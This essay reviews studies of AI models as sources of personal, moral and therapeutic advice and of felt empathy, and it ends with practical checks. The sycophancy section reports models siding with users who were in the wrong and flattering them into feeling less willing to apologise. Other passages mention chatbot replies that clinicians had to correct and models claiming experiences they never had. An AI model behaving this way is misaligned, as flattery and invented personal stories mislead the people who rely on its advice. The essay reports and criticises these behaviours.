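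Both results can be true because scores can correlate highly without matching. If a model predicted that every reaction would be twice as strong as it was, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but someone who relied on the model would expect her friend to be furious about a white lie that would only annoy him. An error this regular is easy to correct once somebody has measured it.

Tests of taste have the same limitation. Models can judge which tastes people find similar, and the colour and sound experiments had similar results, but a cook can't learn from this how much salt a particular guest will like. The guest is the best source, and a model can ask him. It can also ask a patient how much her back hurts, but without a camera it won't see her wince as she sits down.

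### Whether the advice helps

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. Even when the advice had serious consequences, more than 60% said they had followed it.

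But by then the people who had discussed their problems were no better off than those who had chatted about hobbies, and immediately after the conversation they had felt slightly worse. This doesn't show that the advice was bad, because a good suggestion about a job application may take months to help, and talking about a problem can be unpleasant whoever is listening. The trial also can't show whether a friend or a counsellor would have done better, since nobody in it received advice from a human.

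The results for therapy are more encouraging. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot, a chatbot trained on dialogues between therapists and patients, while the others stayed on a waiting list. The Therabot group's symptoms had improved more at both four and eight weeks.

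Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average improvements of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about eating. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without treatment, so the comparison with the waiting list matters more than the percentages. But that comparison can't show whether the therapy itself helped or whether any daily conversation would have helped just as much.

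Staff also supervised Therabot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. The trial is therefore good evidence for a supervised chatbot. The researchers warn that a chatbot without clinicians can be dangerous for someone in a crisis.

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) compared feedback from an OpenAI model with feedback from human therapists. The 263 participants had social anxiety, and most took a nine-week online course. Some received weekly written feedback from a therapist and others from the model. A psychologist checked each of the model's messages but never changed one. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about who wrote the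 feedback and told the rest the opposite.

At the end, the people who received AI feedback scored an estimated 1.15 points worse on a 68-point scale of social anxiety, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI feedback "non-inferior" only if the interval ruled out a disadvantage of 3.32 points, which it did not. People's beliefs about the source of the feedback made no detectable difference to their symptoms either, although 74% had rated human feedback as more credible before treatment.

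A group that took the course with no feedback improved about as much as everyone else who took it. If feedback added little, good and bad feedback would have produced similar results, so these results don't show that the model was about as good as the therapists. The course itself clearly worked, since those who took it ended up 13.64 points better than people on the waiting list.

People may also fail to benefit from what a model knows. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that models now do very well on medical exams, but people who used them to decide what to do about symptoms did no better than people who used traditional methods. One possible reason is that exam questions already contain the important facts, while a patient may not mention that her headache began after a fall, which an experienced doctor would ask about.

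### Advice that people like

Most comparisons of moral advice measure what readers think of it. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution, given how difficult the column's dilemmas are.

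Readers may also be responding to the writing. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral judgments above human ones without knowing which were which. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argued in response that the difference came from style, and noted that undergraduates had written the human answers.

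Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics preferred the model's advice 55.5% of the time, but there were so few of them that this could easily be due to chance. Members of the public preferred it 59.6% of the time, which was probably not due to chance.

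In a second experiment, with 642 people, Meincke and his co-authors asked one group to read only the dilemmas and say whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI. They chose the human 72.6% of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice, with labels, and preferred the human's 53.2% of the time. A third group read the advice without labels and preferred the human's 46.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that people resist AI advice less once they have read some. That is probably right, but the groups also answered different questions. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the other two said which advice was more useful, and someone can find a machine's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a person.

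People can like advice that is bad for them. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of someone who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

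Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a less agreeable one. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends than the others did. They also rated its replies as better and were more inclined to use it again. In the later published version, which had more than 2,400 participants, people thought both kinds of model were equally objective.

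Nobody checked who was to blame in the real quarrels, and some people apologise too readily, so being less willing to apologise is not always bad. But a model that supports its user whatever happened treats these people the same as those who should apologise. Satisfied users are therefore poor evidence that its advice is good.

The flattery probably comes from how the model is trained, rather than from its never having quarreled or reconciled with anyone. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers adjust models to suit what users prefer, and users prefer agreement. A friend who had been through a divorce might also flatter you if he depended on your approval.

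### Taking moral advice on trust

Some philosophers would object to relying on a model's moral advice even if the advice were good. In a 2009 article on moral testimony, Alison Hills imagined Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to realise that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

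If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Hills holds that she doesn't understand why. She could not explain it to anyone else or work out what to think about leather shoes. Hills thinks acting well involves responding to the reasons that make an action right, and Eleanor cannot do this if she is relying only on her friend's word.

This is a good objection to letting someone else do your moral thinking, but it applies as much to wise friends as to machines. Both can also give reasons. If the friend describes how farmers keep the animals and Eleanor sees for herself why this matters, the understanding is hers. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes such proposals, in which a machine asks questions and challenges assumptions but does not give verdicts.

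How well this works depends on whether people can tell good reasons from bad ones. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. But an early version of ChatGPT gave plausible arguments both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how researchers worded the question. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that its advice swayed people anyway. Many of them had presumably read a decent argument without knowing that ChatGPT might as easily have given them the opposite one.

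Getting good advice too easily also carries a risk. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that using AI makes it easier to act as if we were more intelligent than to become so. A manager who asks a model how to handle every complaint may treat her staff fairly for years and still not know how to respond when one of them bursts into tears in front of her.

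Other philosophers think a machine cannot make moral judgments because these depend on having felt joy and suffering. Feelings do seem important to why most people care about cruelty. But the five people who could not feel pain had normal intellects, and there is no reason to doubt that they would see burning someone as wrong. They could perhaps draw on other kinds of suffering, such as grief or humiliation, while a text-only model may have none. We can still test the model's reasoning by giving it new cases and checking whether it can work out which actions people have good reason to condemn.

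Even then, the examiners may disagree about the answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to advise doctors from the verdicts of one medical ethicist. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it told doctors what its trainer would have advised. A language model learns from people with many different views, but its advice can change without warning. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that between two versions, ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas moved towards producing the best overall result and away from respecting individual rights. People who rely on its advice would want to be told about a change that large.

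### Choices that nobody can describe in advance

A model can pass on other people's testimony. It can summarise what a hundred women wrote about their first labour, which should give a better idea of the range of experiences than one sister's story. But it has no such story of its own, so if it writes "When I lost my father", the sentence is false, as was GPT-4's reference to having seen instruction manuals.

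An invented story can still move people. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* reports that readers felt slightly more empathy on average for personal stories written by people than for stories by ChatGPT (4.01 versus 3.83). The gap widened when the researchers disclosed who wrote each story (4.10 versus 3.61). But when ChatGPT wrote a story to match one the reader had told, readers felt more empathy for ChatGPT's story (4.30 versus 3.96), though this advantage was no longer reliable with disclosure.

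A story written to match yours will probably feel true to you whether or not anything like it happened, so the feeling isn't evidence that it did. But you may have learned something if the sister's account of her labour surprises you.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices even genuine testimony is not enough. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she begins with small examples, such as tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, for the first time. You cannot know what it will taste like until you try it. Having a child is like this on a much larger scale, and it may also change what you care about. Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches you something you could not have learned without it and changes what you care about.

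Her argument is about a standard way of making decisions. To choose rationally, you list the possible outcomes of having a child, estimate the probability p of each, give each a value v, and calculate

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Paul objects that you cannot fill in the values if they depend on what being a parent will be like for you. Even if you could, you might value things differently once the child arrives, and it is unclear whether your present or future values should count.

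You could decide by finding out how satisfied other people were, particularly people like you, and a model might be very good at this. Paul thinks this would hand over one of the most personal decisions of your life to statistics about strangers. She suggests that we can choose such experiences to discover what they are like and who we will become.

Paul's argument leaves the model in much the same position as everyone else. Your mother knows what having a child was like for her, but not what it will be like for you. So if Paul is right, we should be wary of anyone who claims to know how such a choice will feel, including people with experience. Many important choices, or parts of them, don't depend on knowing this. You don't need to know what losing a leg feels like to decide against it, and a couple who are considering having a child but can't afford a bigger flat can get sensible help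 with the housing question from an adviser who has never had children.

### Being understood by someone who cares

A grieving man may want to feel understood rather than to get a prediction or a recommendation. Several research teams have tested whether a model can give people like him that feeling, and whether it matters that they know it is a model.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separately varied who wrote a message and who the recipient thought had written it. Messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were truthful, according to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

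Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people respond differently to a reply when they believe a human wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written it. These participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and it shrank when participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot could have answered at once.

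Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between a reply from a person and one from ChatGPT, and truthfully told them which was which. In the first study, people imagined sad events, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They chose the human reply 57% of the time, but those who chose ChatGPT's rated it almost a point higher on a seven-point scale than the others rated the human one. Undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. With better human replies, some by trained crisis responders, people chose the human 62% of the time and ChatGPT's advantage fell to about a fifth of a point.

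People often like a machine's words and still want them to come from a person. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, argued in a 2023 comment that this is because people have limited time and emotional energy, so when someone spends them on you, it shows that you matter to them. A model can produce the same sentences for a million people at once, so its attention isn't evidence of how much you matter.

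Wenger and colleagues' results fit this only partly. Participants gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, but they thought ChatGPT had put in *more* effort than the human writers, presumably judging by the length or detail of its replies. Perry could answer that a convincing appearance of effort is the problem. If a friend cancels his evening to sit with you, the lost evening is part of what he gives you, while a well-written paragraph only looks as if someone gave something up to write it.

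Empathy demands something of the listener, which can also keep people from asking for it. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* quotes a 20-year-old man who wrote to ChatGPT about his father's death. He knew that no human being was behind the replies, and he opened up more for that reason: "I didn't feel I was being a burden".

The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern make a different objection in their paper on obstacles to empathic AI in healthcare. They argue that a doctor's empathy involves an emotional response to the patient, which helps her notice what matters to him. On their view, a machine without emotions could only imitate this empathy, however well it was engineered.

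Part of this objection is a testable claim about results. If feeling something helps a doctor notice that a patient is frightened of going home, a machine without feelings should miss such things. The evidence on recognising emotion in text suggests that models miss less than one might expect. A tired obstetrician may also feel very little and still notice that his patient has stopped asking questions.

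The other part of the objection, about what the patient receives, is stronger. If current models feel nothing, as Wenger and colleagues assume, then their replies don't come from concern for the reader. Some researchers answer that what matters is whether the recipient feels cared for. That can't be all that matters, because a woman whose fiancé is after her money may feel deeply loved. But she is deceived, and someone who knows he is talking to a machine need not be. He may find its replies comforting, as he might a poem or a hymn, without believing that the machine cares about him.

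A man grieving for his father may get better by talking to a chatbot. Users of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist, and their symptoms improved. This shows that treatment can work without the patient being cared for, but the chatbot doesn't give the man someone who remembers his father.

Machines can also help people care for one another. *Human 2.0?* describes a trial in which an AI suggested wording to people replying to someone in distress. Their replies became more empathic, especially among those who had found this difficult at first. However, Rubin and colleagues' findings suggest that the person in distress may value the message less if she suspects an AI helped write it.

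### What to check

A hospital that wants to predict patients' pain with a model should compare the model's predictions with what the patients later report, and check the size of the errors as well as the correlation. It should test the model on patients who describe their own symptoms, including those who say little or write in a second language. A patient who gets advice about painkillers from a model should make sure that a doctor or pharmacist knows what else she takes, and that someone will later ask her whether she is still in pain.

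A model's mistakes about taste usually do little harm, so the best check is to cook the dish and try it. A restaurant or food company can give it to a panel of tasters who don't know which recipe came from the model. Mistakes about food safety can be more serious. A text-only model cannot smell whether the chicken has gone off, and a person with an allergy should read the label on the packet.

*Moral choices.* You can test a model's advice about a quarrel by describing the quarrel again from the other person's point of view, without revealing which side you are on. If the model then supports the other person, its first answer was probably flattery. Stanford researchers found that even telling a model to begin with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Before acting on the advice, it helps to consider whether you could defend the decision to the people it affects without mentioning the model.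 A company that offers such advice should test its model on cases where the user is clearly in the wrong, rather than rely on high user ratings, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

*Grief and distress.* A clinic considering a therapy chatbot should ask whether it has done better than another treatment, not just a waiting list, how many users got worse, and who will respond if someone mentions suicide at three in the morning. The clinic should tell patients that they are talking to a machine and prevent the chatbot from claiming to have been bereaved itself. It should also track whether patients keep talking to other people, since Akbulut and colleagues found that seeking advice from an AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from humans. For the man who lost his father, the conversations with ChatGPT are probably doing him good if they make it easier to ring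 his brother, but he should ring back if he has stopped answering his brother's calls.
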